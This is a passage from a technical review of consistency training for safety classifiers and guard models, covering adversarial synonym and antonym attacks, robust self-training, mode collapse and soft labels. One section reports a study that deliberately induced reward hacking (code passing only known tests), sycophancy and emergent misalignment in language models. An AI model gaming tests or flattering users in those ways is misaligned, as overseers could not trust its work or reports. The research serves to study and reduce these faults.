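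The researchers trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks. In natural language inference, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase identification, it predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. To make the models less sensitive to rewording, the researchers used SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with near-synonyms throughout training.

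They then attacked each model in two ways. A synonym attack searched for synonym replacements that changed the model's answer. An antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. In one example, BERT classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates with 92.2% confidence. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" in one of the questions raised that confidence to 97.6%.

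The table gives results for ordinary training, SAFER and the researchers' own remedy, in that order. Lower attack success rates are better.

| Task and model | Accuracy (%) | Synonym attack success (%) | Antonym attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 84.0 / 83.8 / 84.7 | 36.6 / 10.6 / 25.7 | 57.5 / 63.3 / 34.3 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 87.7 / 86.2 / 87.4 | 30.9 / 10.0 / 27.5 | 55.9 / 67.2 / 33.0 |
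| Duplicate questions, BERT | 90.8 / 90.9 / 90.8 | 21.2 / 4.8 / 15.7 | 44.9 / 50.1 / 16.2 |
| Duplicate questions, RoBERTa | 91.2 / 91.3 / 91.0 | 18.9 / 4.9 / 16.9 | 40.5 / 46.1 / 13.0 |

SAFER sharply reduced fickle errors in all four cases but increased obstinate errors by about 5 to 11 percentage points. Accuracy on the original test texts changed little in three cases and fell by 1.6 points in the fourth, RoBERTa on inference. As with the digits, most of the damage was on inputs that were not in the standard test.

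The remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses contrastive learning, which teaches a model to place similar examples close together in its internal representation and different ones far apart. For each text x, the researchers create a version x_f with synonyms and a version x_o with an antonym. The more successful of their two variants adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

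Here d is the distance between two texts in the model's representation, and m is a required margin. The term is zero only if the antonym version is at least m farther from the original than the synonym version is. If the synonym version is at distance 0.2, the antonym version is at 0.3, and the margin is 0.5, the term is 0.4. Training reduces it by moving the synonym version closer to the original, moving the antonym version farther away, or both.

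Balanced training reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training and roughly preserved accuracy, but it was much less stable than SAFER. For BERT on natural language inference, synonym attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time under balanced training and 10.6% under SAFER. Chen and colleagues present the method as a better trade-off and don't claim to have removed the conflict.

Some of their other results weaken the case for a general law. A milder defence, which trains on synonym attacks that fool the model, reduced both kinds of error for BERT on duplicate questions. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 21.2% to 14.7%, and that of antonym attacks from 44.9% to 36.3%. When the researchers added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, SAFER made obstinate errors more common on duplicate questions but had no significant effect on inference. The generator example depends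 on this kind of edit, so the evidence for it is mixed even within one paper. The antonym success rates also somewhat overstate the error rate, because replacing a word with its opposite does not always change the correct label.

Chen and colleagues also tried toxicity detection, the closest of their tasks to a guard model's work. Even without stability training, adding toxic words failed to change the model's verdict almost 100% of the time. Stability training could hardly make this failure more common, and they omitted the task from their results.

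### Over-invariance in guard models

The closest recent test on guard models, *SafetyPairs* (2025), concerns images. It used image-editing models to make small, targeted changes that reverse whether an image is safe under a given policy. The researchers checked more than 1,500 pairs by hand and found that guard models without further training consistently had more trouble with them. Training on the pairs also helped small guard models learn from fewer examples. The result suggests that guards miss details that determine the correct verdict, but it does not show whether stability training causes the problem.

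*GuardianBench* (2026) uses pair accuracy as its main score, which is useful for such tests. The benchmark contains 1,512 pairs of instructions for a robot or similar system. The two instructions in a pair share a scene but require opposite safety verdicts, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model gets both verdicts right. A model that approves everything would get half of the individual verdicts right but score zero on pair accuracy. The benchmark tests general vision-language models, which process images and text, not dedicated guards.

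The evidence for text guards is indirect. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that the best guard model it tested was more likely to flag a response when the prompt was harmful, whether or not the response itself was harmful. A guard that relies on the prompt in this way can keep the verdict "unsafe" when the response changes from compliance to refusal. However, a compliant response and a refusal differ by more than a small edit, and the test did not involve consistency training.

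Some developers already train against over-invariance. For each subcategory of harm, *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones based on real educational, journalistic, defensive or clinical uses. *Shieldstral* (2026) keeps the text the same and changes the question put to the guard. For a message that promotes violence, the correct answer is "yes" when the question is about violence and "no" when it is about a category the message does not violate. This trains the guard to distinguish between harms, but does not train it to notice a changed word in the message.

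*A²Safe* (2026) comes closer to balanced adversarial training. It trains a system that answers questions about images. One part of the loss trains the system to keep its verdict after harmless edits. Another penalises it when an edit that reverses the correct verdict fails to move its risk score in the right direction by at least a set margin. Consistency training for text guards could use the same combination if someone supplies correct labels for the reversing edits.

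A direct test would measure the pair accuracy of a guard such as Llama Guard 3 on minimally edited texts before and after training it on paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos's results do not show whether pair accuracy would rise or fall. The shift towards stricter verdicts makes this more important to test, since a model can catch more harmful texts by rejecting their harmless counterparts too.

### How correct examples can make a model worse

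*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that extra training examples can increase error even when they are all correctly labelled.

The analysis uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding the results. If there are fewer independent examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The minimum-norm rule selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Large neural networks also have enough parameters to fit their training data in many ways, and the training procedure favours some of these solutions over others.

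A small example with invented numbers follows the paper's reasoning. There are two uncorrelated features, each with a mean of zero. The true weights are (0, 2), so the first feature is irrelevant and the second matters. The first varies a great deal among ordinary inputs, with a variance of 10, while the second has a variance of 1. For a model with weights (w₁, w₂), the average squared error is:

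10(w₁ − 0)² + 1(w₂ − 2)²

With no informative data, the minimum-norm rule gives the weights (0, 0). The error is 10 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4.

Now we add one example in which both features equal 1. Its correct target is 0 + 2 = 2, so the model's two weights must now add up to 2. The pair that does so with the smallest sum of squares is (1, 1), so the error becomes 10 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 11, almost three times as large as before.

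The new example is accurate, but it isn't enough to determine how much each feature contributes to the label, and the minimum-norm rule gives both features equal weight. The model's second weight improves from 0 to 1, but its first weight moves from the correct value of 0 to 1, which causes large errors because the first feature varies so much. In a guard model, the first feature might be aggressive slang, which is common in harmless conversation, and the second might be a rarer sign of real intent to harm. Training on a correctly labelled threat that contains both could lead the model to treat slang as a sign of harm.

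In this example, the extra observation increases the error whenever the first feature's variance is more than three times the second's. If both variances were 1, the error would fall from 4 to 2. It would fall to zero if a second, independent observation determined both weights. The harm therefore depends on too little data and on a mismatch between the rule that selects a solution and the inputs the model receives in practice.

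The added example in this calculation is a new labelled input, not a reworded copy of an old one. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), applies the idea to stability itself. The true function there is a staircase, in which each whole number shares its value with the numbers slightly above and below it. Most inputs are whole numbers, so a straight line fits nearly all of them. Training for stability makes the model form a flat step around each example it has seen. With 40 examples, the resulting curve predicts badly elsewhere, but with 25,000, the model trained for stability has lower error than the one trained without it.

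The same paper reports that adversarial training reduced accuracy on unmodified test images from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training alters the training images with the most damaging small pixel changes it can find. The models trained with and without it both classified every training image correctly, so the drop came from poorer generalisation to new images. The gap narrowed as the training set grew. On handwritten digits, adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on unmodified images.

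The request classifier in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* also learned from very little data, with only eight labelled examples for each type of request. Its accuracy fell by 0.64 points under a consistency loss, which would fit this explanation. But the drop is weak evidence that the loss reduces accuracy, because the standard deviation across the five training runs was larger, at about 1.5 points. The extra loss also made training take 3.4 times as long without improving consistency. The result on the harder dataset is even weaker evidence, because the same paper elsewhere reports 55.3% accuracy for this kind of classifier on that dataset, far above the level in this experiment.

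### Robust self-training

The 2020 paper also offers a way to avoid the loss, called robust self-training. A standard model trains on the labelled data, then labels a large collection of unlabelled inputs. A new model trains on both collections, learning to match the labels on the original inputs and to keep the same answers when those inputs are changed in harmless ways.

In the regression example, the weights must still add up to 2 to fit the new observation, but this method selects the pair whose predictions on ordinary inputs stay closest to the standard model's. The standard model has weights (0, 0), so the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is 10w₁² + w₂². Moving the first weight away from zero now adds ten times as much to this difference as moving the second by the same amount. The difference is smallest at w₁ = 2/11 and w₂ = 20/11.

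| Method | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no informative data | (0, 0) | 4 |
| Minimum-norm model with the extra observation | (1, 1) | 11 |
| Robust self-training with the extra observation | (0.18, 1.82) | 0.36 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression without noise. If the added changes preserve the target and unlabelled data is unlimited, robust self-training never has a higher error than the standard model. Its error on the worst permitted version of each input also equals its ordinary error, so it is stable without losing accuracy.

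The result unexpectedly implies that labels supplied by a model can be useful even when they are wrong. The standard model in the example predicts zero for every input, which is nearly always incorrect. Its labels still help because matching them on ordinary inputs discourages large, unnecessary changes to the weight on the more variable feature. The correct observation then supplies the information the standard model lacked.

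A wrong observation would be much more damaging. If the extra example gave the sum of the weights as −2 instead of 2, the same method would choose about (−0.18, −1.82), and the error would rise to 14.9. For a guard model, paraphrases treated as equivalent must likewise have the same correct verdict. False claims of equivalence harm the method much more than errors in the model's labels on ordinary text.

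An operator could apply the idea by scoring a large sample of ordinary traffic with a frozen copy of the guard model, then training the new version to match those scores while giving paraphrases equal scores. Pinneri and Louizos's loss rewards only agreement, so it has no such anchor. An anchor might have limited the upward drift they saw with mean targets, but it would also preserve many of the old model's mistakes. If the frozen copy rejects every wording of a harmless request, the new model can meet both training goals by rejecting them too.

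The CIFAR-10 experiments from 2020 followed the same pattern as the theory. "Accuracy under attack" in the table means accuracy on images with small pixel changes chosen to fool the model. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against stability.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 0.8% | 95.2% |
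| Adversarial training | No | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| TRADES | No | 55.4% | 84.0% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 0.3% | 96.4% |
| Consistency loss on unlabelled images | Yes | 56.5% | 83.2% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 58.5% | 91.8% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 63.1% | 89.7% |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the ordinary accuracy that adversarial training had lost, and it also improved accuracy under attack. Its ordinary accuracy was still 3.4 points below the standard model's, so the result proved for linear regression held only partly for neural networks.

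The consistency loss is the closest comparison to label-free paraphrase training. It rewarded equal outputs on changed versions of unlabelled images, without also training the model to match labels on the originals. The resulting model had an ordinary accuracy of 83.2%, slightly below that of TRADES without any unlabelled images. Robust self-training with TRADES reached 89.7% using the same 500,000 unlabelled images with labels from the standard model, so training for agreement alone made poor use of the extra data in this experiment.

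The cost also depended on the kind of change. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained models to withstand rotations and shifts instead of pixel noise, ordinary accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy on the worst rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised these figures to 95.8% and 75.1%. Rewording may be more like rotation than like pixel noise, since people naturally produce many versions of the same request. If so, the accuracy cost for guard models could be small or absent, but image experiments cannot show which comparison is better.

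## The case that consistency training needs correct labels

Robust self-training limits the loss of accuracy by training the new model to match a standard model's labels on ordinary inputs, even though some of those labels are wrong. A stricter view is that consistency training needs correct labels. A model's agreement with itself does not show which answer is right, so training that rewards only agreement can make a guard model consistently wrong.

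### What a consistency loss leaves open

A classifier that gives every input the same score has a consistency loss of zero, because the target then equals every score in the set. Researchers call it mode collapse when training drifts to such a constant answer.

A model can reduce a consistency loss computed on probabilities without bringing its logits for two wordings any closer together. For example, if the logits are 2 and 0, the scores are 0.88 and 0.50, and the loss is 0.19 when the target is the mean score. Adding 5 to both logits raises the scores to 0.999 and 0.993 and cuts the loss to 0.003, although the logits are still 2 apart. Pushing every text towards the same verdict is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss.

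Even without collapse, training for agreement reinforces whichever verdict the model already gives to most wordings of a text. The table shows a simple case in which the model judges five wordings independently and is then trained to give all five the majority verdict.

| Chance of judging each wording correctly | Chance that the majority is correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 40% | 32% |
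| 20% | 6% |

If 80 texts belong in the first row and 20 in the last, overall accuracy rises from 68% to about 77%, but accuracy on the 20 difficult texts falls from 20% to 6%. Real wordings are not independent, so the changes would usually be smaller, though in the same direction. A benchmark can therefore show a gain while the model becomes more consistently wrong about a minority of texts. If the model gives every wording of a text the same wrong score, the loss for that set of wordings is already zero, so training on the set does nothing to correct the error.

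### A medical model that answered "yes" to everything

Sadanandan and Behzadan observed a full collapse in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They worked with MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. Its answers to yes/no questions about chest X-rays sometimes changed with the wording. For the same image, it answered "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" but leaned towards "no" for "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing.

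Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained the model only to give matching answers to paraphrased questions. Within one pass through the training data, it answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of test questions whose correct answer was "yes". They explain that a constant answer is easier to learn than a correct and consistent one, because the model doesn't have to use the image or the question.

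They then added a term for accuracy. Let p and q be the model's probabilities over "yes" and "no" for the two wordings, and let y be the correct answer. The combined loss is:

L = ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ [−ln p(y) − ln q(y)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. The second bracket is the cross-entropy on the correct answer, which grows as the model gives that answer less probability.

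Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one wording and 0.6 for the other. The consistency term is 0.27 whichever answer is correct, but the accuracy term is 0.62 if the correct answer is "yes" and 3.22 if it is "no".

The weight λ multiplies the accuracy term, so setting it to zero gives pure consistency training. Sadanandan and Behzadan set it to 1, which they describe as equal weighting, although the two terms can still differ greatly in size, as in the example. In preliminary runs, higher weights reduced the gain in consistency and lower weights risked a partial collapse.

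With the combined loss, the flip rate on 158 test questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% (133 correct answers) to 82.3% (130). The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss of accuracy. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 6. The trained model answered "yes" 76 times and "no" 82 times, close to the true split of 79 each.

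The second dataset, PadChest, came from a Spanish collection of X-rays that the researchers had not used in training. On 250 questions, half with the answer "yes", the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. With that many questions, a 3-point rise is also within chance variation.

The accuracy term alone favours agreement, since it reaches zero only when the model answers both wordings correctly with full confidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report a run with only this term, so it is unclear how many of the flips ordinary training on labelled paraphrases would have removed. Their experiment shows that correct labels prevented the collapse, but not that every label must be correct, because a mix of "yes" and "no" labels would penalise a model that always says "yes" even if some of the labels were wrong.

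### When agreement entrenches a fault

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens when a model already has a fault before consistency training begins. They fine-tuned seven open language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults:

- Reward hacking is exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, such as writing code that passes only the known tests.
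- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy is agreeing with users who are wrong, here about the greatest common divisor of two numbers.
- Spurious correlation is reliance on an irrelevant cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambience.

They then applied seven consistency methods and measured how often each fault appeared before and after. Five methods had the model generate answers, select, revise or score them by some rule, and learn from the results. The other two used pairs of prompts, with and without a cue that encourages the fault. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to give the same answer with the cue as it gives without it. Activation consistency training matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts.

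Africa and Mani call a method non-neutral if it changes the rate of a fault by more than a chosen margin. For methods that select the highest-scoring of several answers, they prove that whether the rate rises or falls depends on how the fault rate varies with the score. Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones contain the fault. A random answer contains it 40% of the time. The better of two answers scores high three times in four, so selection raises the rate to 50%. With four candidates, the rate is 57.5%. If the high-scoring answers contained the fault less often than the low-scoring ones, selection would lower the rate.

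Across all methods, reward hacking became less common in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, spurious correlation in 50% (the rate expected by chance), and sycophancy in only 25%. The two methods based on prompt pairs, which most resemble training on paraphrases, had larger effects. The table gives the average change in the fault rate, in percentage points.

| Fault | Activation consistency training | Bias-augmented consistency training |
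|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Reward hacking took many forms, while sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise. A small and a large model's answers to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

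The sycophancy result also shows why the training target matters. Earlier work applied the same two methods to models that usually answered clean prompts well, so training reinforced good answers. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, and training copied that fault to prompts with a cue. This suggests that consistency training would tend to correct a guard model's mistake if it appears in only a few wordings, and preserve it if it appears in nearly all of them.

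Other results in the paper complicate this account. When the researchers generated only one answer per prompt, which ruled out selection, reward hacking fell by as much, or nearly as much, as it did with more candidates. Simple fine-tuning on the model's own most likely answers also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points, and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Part of the benefit therefore came from further training on self-generated text, not from agreement. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but hardly changed in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

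Labels from a more capable model did not always help either. In one reward-hacking test, replacing some self-generated labels with answers from the original 8-billion-parameter instruction model improved the result, but answers from a 70-billion-parameter model made it worse. The researchers induced all the faults deliberately, and they tested models that write answers, not guard models.

### Labels in toxicity classifiers and reward models

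Researchers trained safety classifiers with both labels and a consistency penalty well before the current guard models. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) found that a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They wanted the classifier to give a comment a similar score if it named a different group.

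Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, takes a labelled comment x and makes a copy x′ in which another identity term replaces the original one. The loss for each comment is:

J(f(x), y) + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary classification loss on the human label y, f(x) is the predicted probability of toxicity, and g(x) is its logit. Here λ multiplies the consistency term, the opposite of its role in the medical experiment. Adding the same amount to both logits leaves the penalty unchanged, so the model can't collapse simply by shifting them together, as it could if the penalty used probabilities. Giving every input the same answer still makes the penalty zero, but the classification loss discourages this.

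The average gap between predictions for a non-toxic comment and its altered copies fell from 0.140 to 0.007 with λ = 1 and to 0.002 with λ = 5. With λ = 5, both example sentences received a toxicity score of 0.14. All the methods tested had an AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one) between 0.962 and 0.964 on the main test set, so overall ranking performance hardly changed.

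However, the classifiers did worse on toxic comments that named a group. The version with λ = 5 missed 83 such comments that the original classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that changing the identity term could change the correct label in 27 of the 83. For example, "That's so gay" uses an identity as an insult, while "That's so straight" usually does not. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. Asymmetry explains only about a third of the new misses, so the penalty also made the classifier miss toxic comments whose label should have stayed the same when the identity term changed.

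They proposed leaving asymmetric pairs out of the penalty. As a simple way to do this, they applied the penalty only to comments that people had labelled non-toxic, because changing the group in such a comment seldom makes it toxic. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, nearly as far as the 0.010 reached when the penalty covered all comments. The classifier had learned to represent different identity terms almost identically, and it used those representations for all comments. Correct labels on the training comments therefore did not prevent over-invariance on comments outside the penalty.

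Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested a similar method on reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it to produce better ones. They added automatic paraphrases to a dataset of scored responses. For a prompt x, a response y with labelled score s, and a paraphrase ỹ, the loss is:

(R(x, y) − s)² + α (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

R is the reward model's score. The researchers set α to 10, so a squared difference between wordings counted ten times as much as a squared error on the label.

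They tested whether the model still ranked the better of two responses higher after 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant text. The table gives ranking accuracy for ordinary training and for training with the paraphrase term.

| Test subset | Original wording, ordinary | Original wording, paraphrase term | Changed text, ordinary | Changed text, paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
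| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase term reduced accuracy on the original wording in all four subsets, despite the labels. It improved accuracy on changed text in three subsets, but not in safety, which is the closest to what a guard model does. Wu and colleagues suggest that this was because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the data also contained no explicit coding or arithmetic examples, as they acknowledge, yet accuracy on changed reasoning problems rose.

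A simpler method, also tested, gave each paraphrase the original's label and had no separate consistency term. On safety texts, paraphrasing lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.8 points. The drop was 3.9 points with the paraphrase term and 2.4 with the simpler method. Across all kinds of change, though, accuracy fell less with the paraphrase term than with the simpler method in every subset.

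Lower accuracy on the original wording may not always mean a worse model. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models to select responses or in training, a language-model judge preferred the results from the more stable model in up to 59% of comparisons. They argue that accuracy on the original benchmark partly reflects overfitting to its style. Their argument could justify some loss of accuracy on the benchmark, but it doesn't justify the safety result, because accuracy there also fell on changed text.

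### Labelled consistency in a guard model

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) applied labelled consistency training to a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model. They took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and presented each in up to five formats: a user's prompt, an assistant's response, a longer conversation, a record of an AI agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. These are different input formats, not paraphrases. For example, a request to leak private data might appear directly in a prompt or as a tool call in the record of an agent's actions.

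One of the loss's three parts trains the model to predict the correct label for each view. Another, a contrastive term, brings two views closer together in the model's internal representation only if they come from the same case and have the same label. If one record of a case shows an agent leaking data and another shows it refusing, the loss pushes them apart. Unlike a penalty on every pair, this protects against over-invariance.

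The third part adjusts the model's confidence. For each view, Pham and colleagues calculate the average probability that the model gives to the correct label on the other views with the same case and label, then move the model's confidence towards that average. If the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.95 on every view of an unsafe case, the predictions agree, but the average for the correct label is 0.05, so the loss penalises the model's confidence. A target based on agreement alone would leave the confidence at 0.95.

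On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, the average F1 score rose from 23.6 for the original guard model to 68.7. Training with the classification loss alone reached 55.7, so labelled examples in new formats account for about 32 of the 45 points gained. The contrastive and confidence terms added the remaining 13. On eight standard tests of prompts and responses, F1 fell by 0.35 points on average, and no score changed by much more than one point.

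The choice of consistency term mattered less once labels were present. When the researchers replaced the contrastive term with plain consistency regularisation, F1 fell by less than one point on each of the three benchmarks. This supports the view that labels matter more than the consistency term. However, the researchers did not measure how often the model's classifications changed between paraphrases, so the result doesn't show how the model responds to rewording. A language model wrote most of the training views, so some of their labels may be wrong.

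### Why label-free guard models did not collapse

Pinneri and Louizos offer the main evidence against the need for labels. They trained six guard models on agreement alone, and none collapsed to a single verdict. With the skew-aware target, accuracy on BeaverTails rose, and the models still flipped on some texts, which a model that always gives the same verdict cannot do.

Their other targets did produce signs of partial collapse. With mean targets, some models no longer gave any text a confidently unsafe score, so the researchers could not calculate a flip rate for that group. They also give no average flip rate for confidently safe originals in the smaller models trained on the mean, which suggests that at least one model's scores had gathered in the middle of the scale. Even so, mean targets reduced accuracy by about 1% on average, far less than the loss in the medical experiment.

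Pinneri and Louizos did not test what prevented a full collapse, so any explanation is an inference. Starting with a trained classifier probably helps, since it already classifies the majority of paraphrases correctly in most sets. But this cannot be enough by itself, because MedGemma was 84% accurate before it collapsed, while the two ShieldGemma models that survived label-free training started at about 48% on their own benchmark.

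Pinneri and Louizos's small LoRA adapters may also have limited the change. They had rank 1 or 2, compared with rank 16 for the medical model. A low rank makes it harder to rewrite what a model has learned, but pushing every score in the same direction may require only a simple change, so a low rank may not prevent it. The number of passes through the data is a weaker explanation, because Pinneri and Louizos made four, while the medical model collapsed within one. The size and number of the updates would be a better comparison.

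The target rule may matter most. In the earlier worked example, one paraphrase set leans towards unsafe and another towards safe, but their means are 0.52 and 0.48, so mean targets would move both sets to nearly the same score. The skew-aware targets of 0.30 and 0.70 keep the sets apart. Over thousands of sets, mean targets could erase differences between texts that the skew-aware rule preserves. Sadanandan and Behzadan's consistency loss had no such rule and simply pulled the two answers in each pair together.

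Researchers could test this explanation by training the same guard model with each target rule, with and without labels. They would need to track the share of texts judged safe and the spread of scores between sets as well as the flip rate, because a collapsed model would have a perfect flip rate.

Adding labels may also take less work than the case for label-free training implies. Sadanandan and Behzadan used 500 labelled question pairs, and Pham and colleagues started from 1,000 cases. Developers who already have a labelled training set can paraphrase its examples and reuse the labels, as long as the original label is correct for each paraphrase.

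## The case for labels that record disagreement

The label-based methods described so far give each example one correct class, but annotators often disagree about the class of examples near the edge of a safety policy. Suppose three of five annotators call a response about lock-picking safe. A majority vote then gives it the same label as a response that all five called safe.

On one view, this majority label causes instability because it puts a sharp boundary where people disagree, so a small change of wording can move a text across it. A soft label, which keeps the proportions of the vote, should make the score change more gradually. The evidence supports part of this view. Soft labels improve calibration and often improve accuracy a little, but it is still unclear whether they reduce label flips under rewording.

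### How each kind of label changes the score

Classifiers usually learn from labels by minimising cross-entropy. For a safety score p and a target t, the loss is:

L = −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p)

The majority label sets t to 1, so the loss is −ln p, which keeps falling until the score p reaches 1. The soft label sets t to 0.6, so the loss is lowest at a score of 0.6.

| Safety score | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
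|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is p − t, where p is the classifier's score and t is the label. At a score of 0.6, the hard label of 1 gives a gradient of −0.4, so training continues to raise the score. The soft label of 0.6 gives a gradient of zero, so training does not change the score. Using the five votes as separate hard labels would give the same average loss as the soft label.

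Suppose a slightly different version of the response gets two votes for "safe" and three for "unsafe". The hard labels for the two versions are 1 and 0, while the soft labels are 0.6 and 0.4. To come within 0.05 of both hard labels, the model's output has to fall from 0.95 to 0.05, a change of 5.9 in the logit. Matching the soft labels requires a change of only 0.8. With hard labels, the same small edit must move the logit about seven times as far.

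Majority labels on contested texts also depend on which annotators happen to vote. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a text safe, and two separate panels of five each labeled a different but equivalent wording of it, their majority votes would produce opposite hard labels about 43% of the time.

### Why a softer score may flip more often

A score of 0.6 is less stable under rewording because it is close to the decision threshold of 0.5. If rewording shifts the logit by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, a text that starts at 0.6 falls below the threshold about 34% of the time, compared with 0.2% for one that starts at 0.95. On this assumption, soft labels make flips on contested texts far more common.

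The assumption may make soft labels look worse than they are, though. If the model trained on hard labels reacts seven times as strongly to a small edit, it may react seven times as strongly to a paraphrase too. Both models would then flip 34% of the time, but a typical unfavourable rewording would take the model trained on soft labels only from 0.60 to 0.36, and the one trained on hard labels from 0.95 to 0.01.

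Soft labels could therefore reduce the binned flip rate for confident originals while leaving the total unchanged or even raising it. The outcome depends on how strongly real guard models react to rewording after each kind of training, which the arithmetic does not determine.

### Early evidence from photographs

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, about 51 per image. They trained eight kinds of image classifier on these photographs, once with the standard single labels and once with the share of people who chose each class.

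Average accuracy on standard CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% with hard labels to 84.5% with soft ones. On images less like the training data, such as zebras, which counted as horses, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The classifiers trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

The researchers also attacked the eight classifiers with small pixel changes. Under the simpler attack, which changes each image once, average accuracy was 20.8% with hard labels and 24.5% with soft ones. Soft labels raised accuracy in five classifiers, lowered it in two and left it the same in one. They also reduced the cross-entropy against the correct label by about half, making the classifiers' wrong answers less confident. A stronger attack, which repeats the change many times, reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft ones,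 so soft labels gave almost no protection against it.

When Peterson and colleagues averaged the human votes over each class, so that every cat had the same soft label, the classifiers matched human judgements less closely than when each image had its own soft label. Drawing a new hard label from an image's votes each time it appeared worked about as well as using its soft label. The benefit therefore came from information about which images were hard, and either kind of label could provide it. Most of the human uncertainty was in about 30% of the images, so a developer could save money by collecting extra judgements only for difficult examples.

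### Learning which annotators to trust

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, applied soft labels to a task closer to that of a guard model. They used two datasets from a security company, one of questions in 15 categories and the other of responses classed as toxic or non-toxic. Each text had labels from three people and three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2).

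They were concerned about classifiers that rely on irrelevant cues. In their example, a response explains how to reach the dark web and includes the phrase "I must remind you that". A classifier may label it harmless because that phrase usually appears in harmless responses. Removing the phrase in a rewording could then change the label.

Their method trains a second, smaller network to weight each annotator's vote separately for every text. Training repeats four steps:

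1. The smaller network assigns weights that add up to 1, and the weighted votes form a soft label.
2. The classifier takes a trial training step on these soft labels.
3. The researchers measure the trial classifier's loss on verified examples, which they group by topic and correct label, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss in the worst group.
4. The classifier takes its real training step with the new weights.

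Suppose three annotators vote "safe" and two vote "unsafe". Equal weights of 0.2 give a soft label of 0.6 for "safe". If the network instead gives the first three a weight of 0.1 each and the other two 0.35 each, the soft label is 0.3, which favors the minority's vote of "unsafe".

The table compares this method with simpler ones. Average accuracy is the mean over groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group.

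| Training labels | Questions, average | Questions, worst group | Responses, average | Responses, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only texts with unanimous votes | 30.6% | 12.9% | 79.7% | 61.3% |
| Majority vote | 73.8% | 66.6% | 79.2% | 59.6% |
| Soft labels, equal weights | 74.8% | 67.7% | 85.5% | 62.6% |
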